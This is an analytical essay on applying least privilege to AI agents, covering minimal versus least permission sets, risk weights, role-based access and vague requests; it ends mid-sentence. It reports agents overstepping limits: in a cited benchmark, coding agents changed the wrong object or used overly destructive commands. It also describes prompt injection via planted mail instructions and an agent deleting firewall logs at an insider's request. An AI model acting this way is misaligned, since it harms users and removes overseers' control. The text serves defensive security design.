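# Whether a Task Given to an AI Agent Has a Single Smallest Set of Permissions

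## What does least privilege ask of an AI agent?

The principle of least privilege is a computer security rule that a program or user should have only the access needed for the work at hand. For example, an administrator following the rule would let a backup program read files but not install software, because making backups doesn't require installing anything. Security agencies and software companies now apply the same rule to AI agents, systems built on language models that carry out tasks for a user by operating other software, such as a mailbox or a company database.

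Least privilege can be hard to apply to an AI agent because it requires knowing which access the task needs. People usually describe an agent's task in a sentence or two of ordinary language, which may not determine a single smallest set of permissions.

### The principle in 1975

The standard wording of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which lists eight design principles for shared computer systems. Under least privilege, every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that an accident or error can do less harm in a program that holds few privileges. They added that privileged programs then interact less, which makes unintended uses of a privilege rarer, and that an investigator who suspects misuse has fewer programs to audit.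 A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, starts from no access, so a designer has to argue for each permission. The argument is that the job needs the permission, so a good deal depends on what "necessary" means.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote for programs and users whose jobs someone had already defined. In their first example, an airline reservations clerk may make bookings, and cancel them for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the passenger lists for certain flights. The airline may want to keep those lists from the reservations clerk, so that a police request for one goes to the right level of management. Managers have already decided all this, and the remaining problem is to make the computer enforce it. Saltzer and Schroeder give no procedure for working out what a job needs, and for their purposes they hardly had to. They also didn't regard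 their eight principles as absolute rules. They wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings", and that a violation is a reason to look at the design again. A human designer who reads the principle that way can work with a vague "necessary", but software that has to compute a set of permissions from it needs a precise definition.

Phone apps largely kept the 1975 arrangement. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe how an Android developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and picks its permissions from a list that the operating system offers. An analyst can then read the app's code and check why it needs each permission. With agents, they write, "there is no app developer and there is no app". The user gives the agent a task in natural language and may change it halfway through, and the agent in effect writes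 a new program for the task each time.

### From a request to a tool call

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI model that chooses its own steps and tools during a task, in contrast to software that follows a fixed script. The model on its own only produces output such as text. Tools connect it to services like email, a calendar or an expense system. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, context and approval prompts. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the scaffold through which a model proposes actions and produces effects outside itself. The agent also needs credentials, typically digital tokens, which an outside service checks before it carries out an operation. A limit on an agent's access works only where the harness or the service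 enforces it. If neither does, a model instructed to stay out of a mailbox can still open it.

Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, describe how an agent turns a request into action. The system combines the user's words with standing instructions about the agent's purpose and with data from memory or outside sources. The model uses these to work out a goal and a plan, often a series of lookups and tool uses. The agent then selects a tool for each step and supplies the details, such as a recipient or a file name. The results return to the model, which may revise the plan and repeat the process. Permissions matter at the tool call, where the operation either succeeds or fails.

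In an example from Anthropic, the list of permissions grows during the task. A user asks an agent for help submitting the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorise the expense and file it, so it needs access to the photos and the expense system. Then the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it might ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Few people reading the original request would have listed the shared drive. Whether the task required it depends on what counts as submitting the receipts, since the agent could have filed the others and handed the hotel bill back to the user.

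### A request to work with

Suppose an employee types "Tell my team when the product review is" to an assistant that can connect to a calendar, a mailbox and the company's team chat. Four permissions are candidates:

- read calendar
- read email
- post to team chat
- send email

A permission here is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word similarly, distinguishing permission to read from permission to write. Some products already divide permissions this finely. Anthropic lets users mark each kind of action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked, so a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

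The grant is the set of permissions the agent receives for the task. Four candidate permissions allow sixteen possible grants, including the empty one and the full one. Least privilege is supposed to determine which grant is right.

The word "task" can mean either an interpretation of a request or a plan for carrying it out. An interpretation is one reading of the request, definite enough to determine whether an outcome satisfies it. An example is "The six people who report to me should learn today what date the calendar gives for Thursday's review." The request as typed is not yet an interpretation because it doesn't specify who is on the team or which review the employee means. A plan is a particular sequence of operations that would carry out one interpretation, such as looking up the review in the calendar and then posting the date in the team chat.

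That plan needs two of the four permissions, in the sense that one of its steps fails if either is removed. Whether the task itself needs those two is in dispute, because a different plan for the same task might use neither.

### The wording of current guidance

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They call strict adherence to least privilege "critical" and tell organisations to limit an agent's privileges "to the minimum required for its task". Elsewhere they measure the minimum against the agent's function, role or "approved tasks", and an appendix adds sub-tasks, with elevated rights that end as soon as the sub-task does. The minimum can differ depending on which of these is used. An agent working as an office assistant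 may well use all four permissions over a week, but that does not show that the request about the product review needs all four.

The agencies' examples of excess are a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it should see only those of the user who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. These examples show that a grant can be plainly too large, but not how small the right grant would be.

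In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access to the file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. The agent needed the right to delete logs to do what the insider asked, but not to do what the organisation had set it up for. So "its task" has to mean something other than the words of the latest request, and the agencies do not specify what.

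They do recognise that requests can be vague. They say agents differ from earlier language-model systems partly in "accomplishing underspecified objectives", which leave open which actions the user wants. They advise specifying clear, constrained objectives with explicit prohibitions, and checking that the system has interpreted the intent correctly before it acts. This is reasonable, but it removes the vagueness first and doesn't help decide what a vague request needs.

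Díaz and colleagues at Google deliberately depart from the older reading of least privilege. Traditional practice minimises permissions once and leaves them alone, whereas they want an agent's permissions "dynamically aligned with its specific purpose and current user intent". A general-purpose agent, for instance, would lose the ability to delete files while working on a piece of creative writing. Permissions would then depend much more closely on the individual request, so interpreting the request correctly would matter more. Their example of an ambiguous instruction is "email Mike about the project update", which could lead an agent to pick the wrong contact and disclose something sensitive. They present how an agent should handle such instructions as a question for developers to consider.

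Microsoft's July 2026 guidance recommends task-based roles, which are named bundles of permissions, "scoped to the specific resources and data the agent needs". It advises designers to match roles to the "smallest meaningful units of work", such as creating a draft ticket, and then narrow each role by resource, data type and operation. The agent has a minimal role by default and receives further privileges for a limited time when a workflow "genuinely requires higher privilege". Microsoft also warns against judging permissions one at a time, because an agent with access to email, files and a code repository can combine that access in ways nobody approved.

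All of this assumes that people know the work in advance. That is fair for a process that runs the same way every day, and the method probably works well there. It is less useful for a request that nobody foresaw. A designer could prepare one role for looking up calendar events and another for posting announcements, but when the employee's request about the product review arrives, something still has to choose those two over the roles for searching and sending mail. Microsoft's guidance includes no method for making that choice. An earlier Microsoft post, *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth*, recommends starting with no permissions and requiring a deliberate authorisation decision for every tool call and data access, preferably one that lasts only as long as a specific task. This ensures that somebody makes a decision but provides no way to test whether it matches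 the need.

Christodorescu and colleagues write that an agent's privilege "needs to be predicted from the task description", and they list doing this securely among the open research problems. Their example is a browser agent told to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". (GitLab is a site where programmers store code and discuss numbered issues.) They derive a policy that lets the agent navigate to issue 745 and write in the comment box, but touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. This policy is easy to derive because the instruction specifies the site, the issue and the operation, but the request about the product review specifies no source for the date and no channel for the message. Even the GitLab policy goes out of date as soon as the user follows up with "summarize issue 745 for me". By then the agent has untrusted text from the page in its context, so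 it is risky to let the agent's own reading determine the new policy.

### The challenge and the replies

The case against a fixed meaning of "needs" has three parts, all of which apply to the running request. First, a request can have several meanings. "My team" may mean the people who report to the employee or everyone who works on the product. Second, even with one meaning, the agent can carry out the request in several ways. The date may be in both the calendar and an email thread, and the message can go out by chat or by email. Third, extra access can improve the result. An agent that has found the date in the calendar might also search the mailbox and discover that the organiser moved the review yesterday. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a trade-off between "providing more access for better task performance" and restricting access as least privilege requires. If the challenge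 is right, the 1975 formula does not identify a single set of permissions until someone has chosen a meaning, a route and a standard of success.

A system might still arrive at a definite minimum in four ways. It could infer the permissions from the request and its context. It could fix a plan before acting and grant exactly what that plan uses. It could compare the available plans and choose the one that needs the least access. Or it could confirm with the user what the request means before granting anything.

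## Can one task have several smallest permission sets?

Suppose the employee who typed "Tell my team when the product review is" means that their six direct reports should learn the date today, and doesn't mind where the agent finds it or how it sends the message. The calendar and an email thread give the same date, and all six read both the team chat and their email. The meaning of the task is now settled, so any remaining difficulty comes from choosing where to find the date and how to send it.

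### Minimal sets and least sets

A sufficient set is a set of permissions with which the agent can carry out at least one adequate plan. A plan is adequate if it reaches the quality threshold, the level of success that counts as doing the task. Three more definitions build on this one:

- A minimal set is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any one of its permissions.
- A least set is a sufficient set that lies inside every other sufficient set.
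- A necessary permission is one that belongs to every sufficient set.

People use "the minimum permissions" for both minimal and least sets, but the two require different checks. An administrator can check that a set is minimal just by trying to remove permissions from it, while checking that it is least requires comparing it with every other set that would work. A task can have many minimal sets but at most one least set, because two least sets would each contain the other and so be identical.

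The argument assumes only that adding a permission never makes a sufficient set insufficient. This assumption is safe because the agent can ignore the added permission and follow the plan that worked before. An organisation may still forbid the larger set, for instance by a rule that nobody may both prepare and approve a payment, but that does not make the set insufficient for the task.

Given that assumption, the minimal sets determine all the sufficient ones. Going through any sufficient set one permission at a time, and dropping each permission if the rest are still sufficient, leaves a minimal set. So every sufficient set is a minimal set, possibly with extras, and any minimal set with extras is sufficient. No minimal set contains another, because the larger one would then include an unnecessary permission. Mathematicians call a collection of sets with this property an antichain.

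A task has a least set of permissions if and only if its necessary permissions are enough to complete it. If they are enough, they form the least set because every sufficient set contains them. Conversely, a least set would be contained in every sufficient set, so all its members would be necessary, and the necessary permissions would therefore be enough.

### Nine grants that work

For the product review, the agent needs a source for the date and a channel for the message. The source can be the calendar, the mailbox or both, and the channel can be chat, outgoing email or both. So 3 × 3 = 9 of the 16 possible permission sets are sufficient. The other seven are the empty set, the four single permissions, both sources with no channel, and both channels with no source.

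Four of the nine are minimal:

- read calendar and post to team chat
- read calendar and send email
- read email and post to team chat
- read email and send email

No least set exists. It would have to be contained in both the first set and the last, which share no permissions, so it would be empty, and the agent can do nothing without permissions. No single permission is necessary either. If a security reviewer asks whether the task needs calendar access, the correct answer is no, and the same is true of each of the other three permissions. But if the reviewer removed all four for that reason, the agent would be unable to act.

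Suppose the reviewer instead starts from the full grant and tries removing each permission in turn, keeping only those the task still needs. The order is read calendar, read email, post to chat, send email. The reviewer can remove calendar access because the mailbox also has the date, and chat access because email also reaches the team. That leaves the two email permissions. In the reverse order, the same procedure leaves the calendar and chat permissions. Both sets are minimal, and which one the reviewer ends up with depends on the order of removal.

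Small changes to the facts can give the task a least set again. If some of the six never open the team chat, the agent must be able to send email, but it can still get the date from either the calendar or the email thread, so two minimal sets remain. If the email thread also doesn't mention the date, the least set is reading the calendar and sending email. The instruction in the first section to comment on GitLab issue 745 also has a least set, because it leaves the agent so little choice in how to carry it out.

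### How many there can be

The number of minimal sets grows quickly with the number of steps. If a task has *k* steps, and each step has two alternatives that use separate permissions, there are 2^*k* minimal sets, so ten steps give 1,024. More generally, if no permission serves two steps or two alternatives, the number of minimal sets is the product of the numbers of alternatives at each step.

Sperner's theorem (1928) limits how many minimal permission sets any task can have. With *n* candidate permissions, there can be at most C(*n*, ⌊*n*/2⌋) minimal sets, which is the number of ways to choose half of the permissions, rounding down. The limit is 6 for four permissions, 252 for ten and 184,756 for twenty.

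The proof counts the orders in which all *n* permissions can be granted one at a time. There are *n*! such orders, and a minimal set of *k* permissions comes first in *k*!(*n* − *k*)! of them, which is a fraction 1/C(*n*, *k*) of the total. No order can begin with two different minimal sets, because one would then lie inside the other, so the fractions for all the minimal sets add up to at most 1. Each fraction is smallest when *k* = ⌊*n*/2⌋, so there can be at most C(*n*, ⌊*n*/2⌋) minimal sets. In the running request, each of the four minimal sets comes first in 4 of the 24 orders, for a total of 16. The other 8 orders begin with both sources or both channels.

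Few real tasks will come near the limit on minimal sets, but two are enough to rule out a least set. A task reaches the limit when any half of its permissions will do, as when an agent can estimate national sales from any five of ten regional databases. If a task instead has independent steps, each needing any one permission from its own group, twenty permissions give at most 1,458 minimal sets.

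### When services bundle permissions

So far each permission has covered one kind of operation. Services often offer broader permissions called scopes, which are named bundles of operations. Suppose the mail service has a single scope for reading and sending. The task then has two minimal sets, which are the mail scope alone and the calendar and chat together. Anyone who chooses the set with fewer items would pick the mail scope and give the agent access to the whole mailbox.

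*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) measured how often bundling leaves a task without a single smallest grant. Microsoft and Google publish tables of the permissions or scopes that authorise each operation. Xu built tasks by grouping related operations from these tables, then searched for every minimal grant, comparing grants by the operations they allow. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had more than one minimal grant, depending on the type of authorisation. The figure for Google's services was 3.2%, and Xu links this lower rate to Google's finer scopes.

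The tasks come from the tables, so these percentages describe the two catalogues, not everyday requests. Each of Xu's tasks also lists its operations in advance, so the percentages leave out any additional choice between routes, such as the one between the calendar and the mailbox.

In principle, a vendor can fix the bundling problem. If two competing grants both cover the task, the operations they share also cover it, so a new scope with only those operations would be smaller than either grant. This fix doesn't help with the product review, because its four permissions are already narrow and the calendar-and-chat and email-only grants share nothing that a vendor could package into a new scope.

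### Would any minimal set do?

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle can fairly be read as requiring a minimal set of permissions, not a least set. They wanted a designer to justify each permission, and with a minimal set the designer always can, because removing any permission makes the job fail. On this reading, the agent should take any minimal set and proceed with the task.

But the argument shows only that each permission is needed if the rest of the set stays the same. Permission to read and send email is a minimal set for announcing the review, but it also gives the agent access to all of the employee's correspondence and a way to send it to strangers. If one of those messages contains planted instructions, the agent could follow them and forward private mail. An agent with access to only the calendar and team chat can announce the review just as well, but it can't forward the mail.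 Saltzer and Schroeder's aim of limiting the damage from an error therefore favours the calendar and chat. A rule that accepts any minimal set prevents the agent from having permissions it could drop, but still allows a set that is more intrusive than the task requires.

The choice between minimal grants matters much more for some tasks than for others. Xu compared the widest and narrowest minimal grants for each task that had several. The widest typically allowed about twice as many operations as the narrowest on Google, and a little over three times as many on the two main parts of Graph. For many tasks, then, choosing any minimal grant would do no great harm. But in about a sixth to a quarter of the distinct cases, the widest allowed at least ten times as many operations. For example, one Graph task is to list and create records of which applications have been given access. Either of two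 permissions is enough for it, but one reaches 11 endpoints (the addresses at which a service accepts requests) and the other reaches 355. The broader permission still counts as minimal because the narrower one covers something that the broader one leaves out.

Counting operations is a crude way to measure danger, since looking up a time zone counts as much as deleting an account. Xu therefore used four measures: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services within reach, and whether any administrative functions are included. Xu then gave six frontier models a list of minimal and larger grants for each of 285 Graph tasks and told them to choose the one that gave the least additional authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another grant on the list was at least as good as the chosen one on all four measures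 and better on at least one. Models can therefore choose a minimal grant almost every time and still often miss a better one. Because the models chose from a prepared list, the result doesn't show how often working agents ask for too much.

### Putting a price on each permission

The obvious way to choose among several minimal sets is to give each permission a weight for its risk, add up the weights in each sufficient set, and take the set with the lowest total. If every weight is positive, that set is always minimal, because removing an unneeded permission would lower the total.

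Suppose a company gives reading the calendar a weight of 2, reading email 5, posting to chat 1 and sending email 3. The four minimal sets then have total weights of 3, 5, 6 and 8, and reading the calendar and posting to chat has the lowest. If the chat includes outside contractors, the company might raise the weight for posting there to 4. Reading the calendar and sending email would then have the lowest total, 5. If instead the calendar shows job interviews and medical appointments, the company might raise the weight for reading it to 6. Reading email and posting to chat would then have the lowest total, 6.

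| Minimal set | First weights | Chat at 4 | Calendar at 6 | Both changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Read calendar, post to chat | 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Read calendar, send email | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Read email, post to chat | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Read email, send email | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A different permission set has the lowest score in each column. The email-only set scores 8 throughout, and moves from last place to first because the other sets' scores rise. The request, the plans and the sufficient sets stay the same.

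For any task, weights can be chosen so that any given minimal set has a lower total weight than every other sufficient set. Suppose each of the chosen set's *m* permissions has a weight of 1 and every other permission has a weight of *m* + 1. The chosen set's total weight is then *m*. Any other sufficient set must include at least one outside permission, since no smaller part of the chosen set is sufficient, so its total weight is at least *m* + 1. Knowing which sets are sufficient therefore doesn't determine which weights to use. That depends on a judgement about what the organisation wants to protect.

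The judgement may be easy. In the running request, anyone who thinks reading mail is worse than reading the calendar, and sending email is worse than posting to the team, will prefer the calendar and chat, whatever exact weights they choose. Weights are more contentious when the risks differ in kind. In Xu's data, one BigQuery task, reading a project's basic details from Google's data service, has two minimal grants. One allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something, and the other allows 565, of which only 61 do. A company worried about leaks could reasonably prefer the first because it allows fewer operations, while one worried about sabotage could prefer the second because it can do less damage to data. Two of Xu's four measures gave opposite rankings for 28.7% of the competing pairs on Google, and for 15.7% to 23.4% on the main parts of Graph.

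Published weights tend to be coarse. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. If posting and sending both count as writing, all four sets for the product review have a cost of 4. The weights deliberately leave out confidentiality, which is covered by a multiplier that rises as an agent comes closer to combining sensitive data, untrusted input and a channel for sending or changing things. Someone still has to decide which resources are sensitive. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their cost is "not an objective measure" of how privileged an action is, and describe it as a signal that administrators define to rank alternatives.

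Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4, but these ratings are too coarse to rank many competing grants. When Xu rated each grant by its most powerful permission, 67.4% of competing pairs tied in one of the two main modes and 74.4% tied in the other. One permission that reaches 11 endpoints and another that reaches 355 are both rated 4.

### The same problem with roles

Access-control researchers studied this problem well before AI agents. Many organisations use role-based access control, in which people get their permissions through roles such as "accountant". Someone with several roles can activate just some of them for a session. The user authorization query problem is to choose which roles to activate so that they cover the permissions the user requests, with as few extra permissions as possible.

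Wickramaarachchi, Qardaji and Li (2009), in *An Efficient Framework for User Authorization Queries in RBAC Systems*, looked for combinations of roles that give a session every permission it must have and none beyond those it may have. Rules may also forbid certain roles from being active together. With *n* roles there are 2^*n* combinations to try, so their search abandons a branch once it can't beat the best answer so far. The search replaces that answer only when it finds a better one, so if two combinations tie for best, it returns the one it reached first.

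In *Set Covering Problems in Role-Based Access Control*, Chen and Crampton (2009) connected such questions to the set cover problem, the problem of covering a collection of items with the available sets. They gave a quick procedure for removing redundant roles, much like the reviewer's procedure above, and noted that different runs can give different results. In their example, it ends with two roles if it takes them in one order and three if the order is reversed. Neither result contains a redundant role, so a set from which nothing can be removed may still not be the smallest by count.

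An earlier version of the problem asked for the fewest roles. Chen and Crampton saw "no good reason" to prefer one set of roles over another that confers the same permissions just because it has fewer roles. They thought the choice should depend on the extra permissions that come with the roles. They had already proposed a version of the problem based on this idea in *Inter-domain role mapping and least privilege* (2007). In 2009 they proved that version NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

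Even with unlimited computing time, there may be no single smallest set. In another of Chen and Crampton's examples, a user needs permissions 1 and 2. Of the four available roles, the first grants permissions 1 and 3, the second 2 and 3, the third 1 and 4, and the fourth 2 and 4. Activating the first two roles also gives the user permission 3, and activating the last two also gives permission 4. Each pair grants one extra permission, which is the fewest possible. If permission 3 lets the user read salaries and permission 4 lets the user delete backups, you can't choose between them by counting extra permissions.

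These problems are easier than the agent's in one respect, because the user states the required permissions. Ties arise only from how administrators grouped permissions into roles. An agent given a task described in a sentence must also choose which permissions are required.

Basin, Burri and Karjoth (2012), in *Optimal Workflow-Aware Authorizations*, asked which arrangement to choose when several satisfy least privilege. Their example is a company's procedure for paying invoices, in which the person who approves a payment must not have prepared it or checked the invoice or the goods. Different assignments of staff to steps can satisfy these rules. Least privilege, they wrote, "does not provide the final answer", so they added a cost function and had software search for the lowest-cost arrangement. The function can include the work of changing people's access and the new arrangement's upkeep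 and risk. The organisation supplies the costs, so the method depends on judgement, as the weights above do.

### Taking a photo on Android

An Android app that needs a photo can request the CAMERA permission and operate the camera itself. It can also, without any permission, send the system a request, called an intent, for a separate camera app to take the picture and return it. If both routes are adequate, the empty set of permissions is sufficient. The empty set is contained in every other set, so it is the least set, and CAMERA is unnecessary. On its Android Developers site, Google likewise currently advises developers whose users take pictures with the phone's own camera app to use the intent and not declare CAMERA.

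CommonsWare's *The ACTION_IMAGE_CAPTURE Fallacy* (2015) disputes that the two routes are equally good. The intent opens whichever camera app the user has, and those apps behave differently. Some return a portrait photo on its side, with a note in the file that it needs rotating, and only some mirror pictures from the front camera. An app that asks for a small image might receive a thumbnail of 120 by 80 pixels or something several times larger, because nothing specifies how small it should be. CommonsWare concludes that the intent is fine only when the details of the picture don't matter much. Camera apps may have become more consistent since 2015, but the logic doesn't depend on that. The least set is empty for a profile picture that nobody will look at closely, but it consists of CAMERA for an app that needs every photo in a predictable format, because the intent isn't an adequate plan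 for that app.

The permission-free route also works only because another program has access to the camera. An AI agent can likewise leave part of a task to someone else. It could look up the review date and draft the message for the employee to send, which requires neither chat nor outgoing email. If it also asked the employee for the date, it would need no permissions at all. Whether these plans count as telling the team depends on how much of the work the employee expected the agent to do.

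## What if the request can mean several things?

The nine sufficient sets for announcing the product review all depend on reading the employee's message as a request to tell six direct reports a date that is already in the calendar. The employee didn't state this, and may have wanted the assistant to find a time for the review and then announce it, which takes permissions that weren't among the four candidates.

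### Underspecification and ambiguity

A request is underspecified when its words and the available context don't settle which actions the user wants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes this from ambiguity, which is a property of language. "Cancel the table" is ambiguous because it could refer to furniture or a restaurant booking, but an agent that finds one dinner reservation and no furniture orders knows what to cancel. "Delete the report" has a plain meaning, yet it is underspecified if the folder holds three reports. In one of the paper's examples, an agent told to "handle" a pending request takes this to mean paying overdue tickets, when the user might have wanted it to decline the request or only report it.

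A request that has several meanings is different from one that can be carried out in several ways. Two plans serve the same interpretation when the user would accept the outcome of either. If the employee doesn't care whether the team hears by chat or by email, the agent can use either. But if the employee wanted someone to set a date, an agent that only looks for a date has done the wrong task.

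The formal rule that She and colleagues propose can blur this distinction. It approves a tool call only if the request and the agent's earlier findings support no other distinct call for the same subtask. Suppose the subtask is "tell the team the date". Posting to chat and sending email both fit, so the rule, applied literally, would stop the agent, although the employee is happy with either. The result also depends on how the agent words its plan. If the plan instead described the subtask as "post the date in the team chat", only the post would fit, and it could go ahead.

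Even so, the software built on the rule was good at noticing open requests, though noticing one doesn't reveal which meaning is right. On 148 recorded runs in which an agent had departed from what the user wanted, most of them involving underspecified requests, it missed an average of 2.1% across 11 models. The same models missed 44.3% when simply asked to judge the action. On 34 runs where the agent had acted properly, the software intervened in 14.5% and the simpler method in 10.9%, a difference too small to mean much with so few runs.

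### Two meanings of the product review

Suppose the employee's message has two possible meanings. On the reporting meaning, the review already has a date and the agent should tell the team. On the scheduling meaning, nobody has set a date, so the agent should find a time that suits everyone, enter it in the calendar and announce it. To set aside the choice of route, suppose also that the company wants the agent to use the calendar and the team chat, but not email.

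Reporting now has a least set of two permissions, reading the employee's calendar and posting to the team chat. Scheduling has a least set of four, those two plus seeing colleagues' availability and writing to the calendar. Each interpretation has its own family of sufficient sets, and the agent can't tell from the message which family applies.

The smallest grant that works under either meaning is the union of the two least sets, which here is the four-permission set. In general, if every interpretation has a least set, a grant is sufficient for all the interpretations exactly when it contains all those least sets. But if the employee meant reporting, two of the union's permissions are unnecessary, so it isn't the least set for the intended job.

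Suppose messages like this one mean scheduling 20% of the time. The narrow grant of two permissions then fails in 20% of cases. The wide grant of four never fails for lack of access but leaves two permissions unused in 80% of cases, an average of 1.6 per request.

Choosing between them requires deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. If a failure causes a loss of *f* and each unneeded permission a loss of *u*, the narrow grant has an expected loss of 0.2*f* and the wide grant 1.6*u*. The wide grant is better only if a failure is more than eight times as bad as an unneeded permission. More generally, if the wider meaning has probability *p* and needs *n* extra permissions, the wide grant is better when *f* > *nu*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If *p* were 5% instead of 20%, a failure would have to be more than 38 times as bad. The employee's message doesn't specify the probability or the losses.

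This calculation assumes that an unneeded permission does no harm, so it overstates the case for the wide grant. An agent that can write to the calendar might mistake a reporting request for a scheduling request and move a review that the organiser arranged weeks ago. The narrow grant makes that impossible. Its failures can also be fairly harmless, because the agent looks in the calendar, finds no review and tells the employee so. The narrow grant therefore looks better for this request, even though it fails one time in five.

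### The likeliest meaning, every meaning or the common part

Whoever sets the grant could cover only the most likely meaning, cover every meaning, or allow only the permissions that all the meanings share. For the product review, the first and third options give the same grant, because reporting is the most likely meaning and scheduling needs everything that reporting needs. If 80% of such messages meant scheduling, covering the most likely meaning would take four permissions, but the meanings would still share only two.

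The permissions common to all the meanings are much less useful when the meanings don't overlap. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to "delete the old branch" (a branch is a separate line of work on the same code), and three branches fit the description equally well. Each branch is a separate resource, so deleting each one takes a different permission. The agent can already see all three, so only the right to delete is in question.

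| Grant | Delete permissions | Chance it covers the right branch | Average number unneeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One guessed branch | 1 | 1 in 3 | 0.67 |
| All three branches | 3 | Certain | 2 |
| What the meanings share | 0 | None | 0 |

When a request to delete a branch could refer to several branches, the narrowest grant that can finish the job is no longer safe, because it relies on a guess about which branch the programmer meant. If the guess is wrong, the agent has permission to delete only a branch the programmer wanted to keep. Granting only the permissions common to every meaning is safe, but the agent then can't finish the job under any of them.

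### How coding agents treat vague instructions

An agent with a wide grant might still behave well by stopping when it can't tell what the user means. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents do this. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers DevOps, the work of building software and keeping it running. The 69 task families include deleting stale branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour.

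For each family, Ji and colleagues wrote one fully explicit instruction and derived 31 variants from it, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The variants differ along three axes:

- Intent clarity has four levels. The clearest states the action in full, while the others remove context and add hints that the system is in live use.
- Target certainty also has four levels, from a unique name down to phrases like "the old one" that fit several objects.
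- Blast radius has two levels. The wording places the same operation either on a contained system or on a shared or production system, where a mistake would affect other people.

These axes match the information an access-control system needs about a request besides who is making it, namely the action, the object and the environment. Only the wording changes within a family, not the tools, files or intended action, so the agent always has enough access to do the wrong thing.

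Ji and colleagues ran five combinations of model and harness with approval prompts turned off: Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini in Codex and OpenCode, and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode. A program then compared the state of the system before and after each run. Using fixed rules rather than a language model's judgment, it scored whether the agent had performed the intended action, changed the wrong object, or gone beyond the necessary scope, for instance by using a more destructive command than the job required.

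Depending on the combination, the agent crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. In their abstract, Ji and colleagues give this range as a share of all runs, but their detailed results show that it excludes runs in which the agent did nothing. With Codex-5.1-mini in Codex, for example, the agent crossed a boundary in 32.6% of all runs and succeeded cleanly in 15.5%, so it acted in 48.1% of runs and crossed a boundary in 67.8% of those. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

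The results depended heavily on what the wording left open. The next table gives them as shares of the runs in which an agent acted, pooled over the five combinations. One run can count in both of the last two columns.

| Change in wording | Only the intended action | Wrong object | Excessive scope |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Target, clearest to vaguest | 67.9% to 8.6% | 9.6% to 75.1% | 31.4% to 87.0% |
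| Intent, clearest to vaguest | 50.9% to 29.4% | 31.9% to 50.4% | 47.3% to 66.3% |
| Blast radius, contained to shared | 42.4% to 43.0% | 37.3% to 37.6% | 54.9% to 54.3% |

Agents can often work out what a vaguely worded action means if the object is clear, but when the object is unclear, they tend to pick a plausible one from what they see around them and act on it. Vagueness doesn't explain every violation. Even when the instruction named the exact object, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, though some of those instructions were vague about the action.

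Vague wording made the agents only somewhat less likely to act. They acted in 72.3% of runs when the intent was clearest and 58.5% when it was vaguest, and the rate fell by a similar amount between the clearest and vaguest targets. Wording that placed the operation on a shared or production system made almost no difference, with agents acting in 64.0% of those runs and 65.5% of the others.

How often the agents asked the user a question varied widely. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of all its runs, while Haiku in Claude Code asked in 44.5%. The rate also depended on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit way to do it. No combination of model and harness refused outright in more than 2.5% of runs.

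Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the pattern for intent was less regular. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level of intent, 63.1% at the third level and 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues think a missing target leaves the agent with an obvious question, such as which of three branches to delete, while a very vague intent gives it nothing specific to ask about. This explanation seems plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

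How often agents overreached also depended on the type of system. On seven kinds of task that change a single object, such as an issue or a build file, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. Commands in those two areas work through shared machinery, so they easily affect more than the object the user named. A single penalty *u* for every unneeded permission is therefore too simple, because a spare permission over shared infrastructure exposes much more than one over a single file.

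These rates come from a handful of models, at least two of them small, working without approval prompts. Stronger models may well do better. The results are most useful as evidence about the wide grant, because they show that an agent with enough access for several meanings can't be relied on to stop and find out which one applies.

### One verb, two actions

A single verb can make a request ambiguous. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks for *AGENTABSTAIN* to test whether agents know when to hold back. One task in each pair is clear, and the other contains a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop. In 30 pairs, the change gives the request two or more meanings that call for different results. For example, the clear instruction in one pair is to revise an email and save it as a draft without sending it. The changed instruction is to "finalize" the draft, which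 could mean saving it or sending it.

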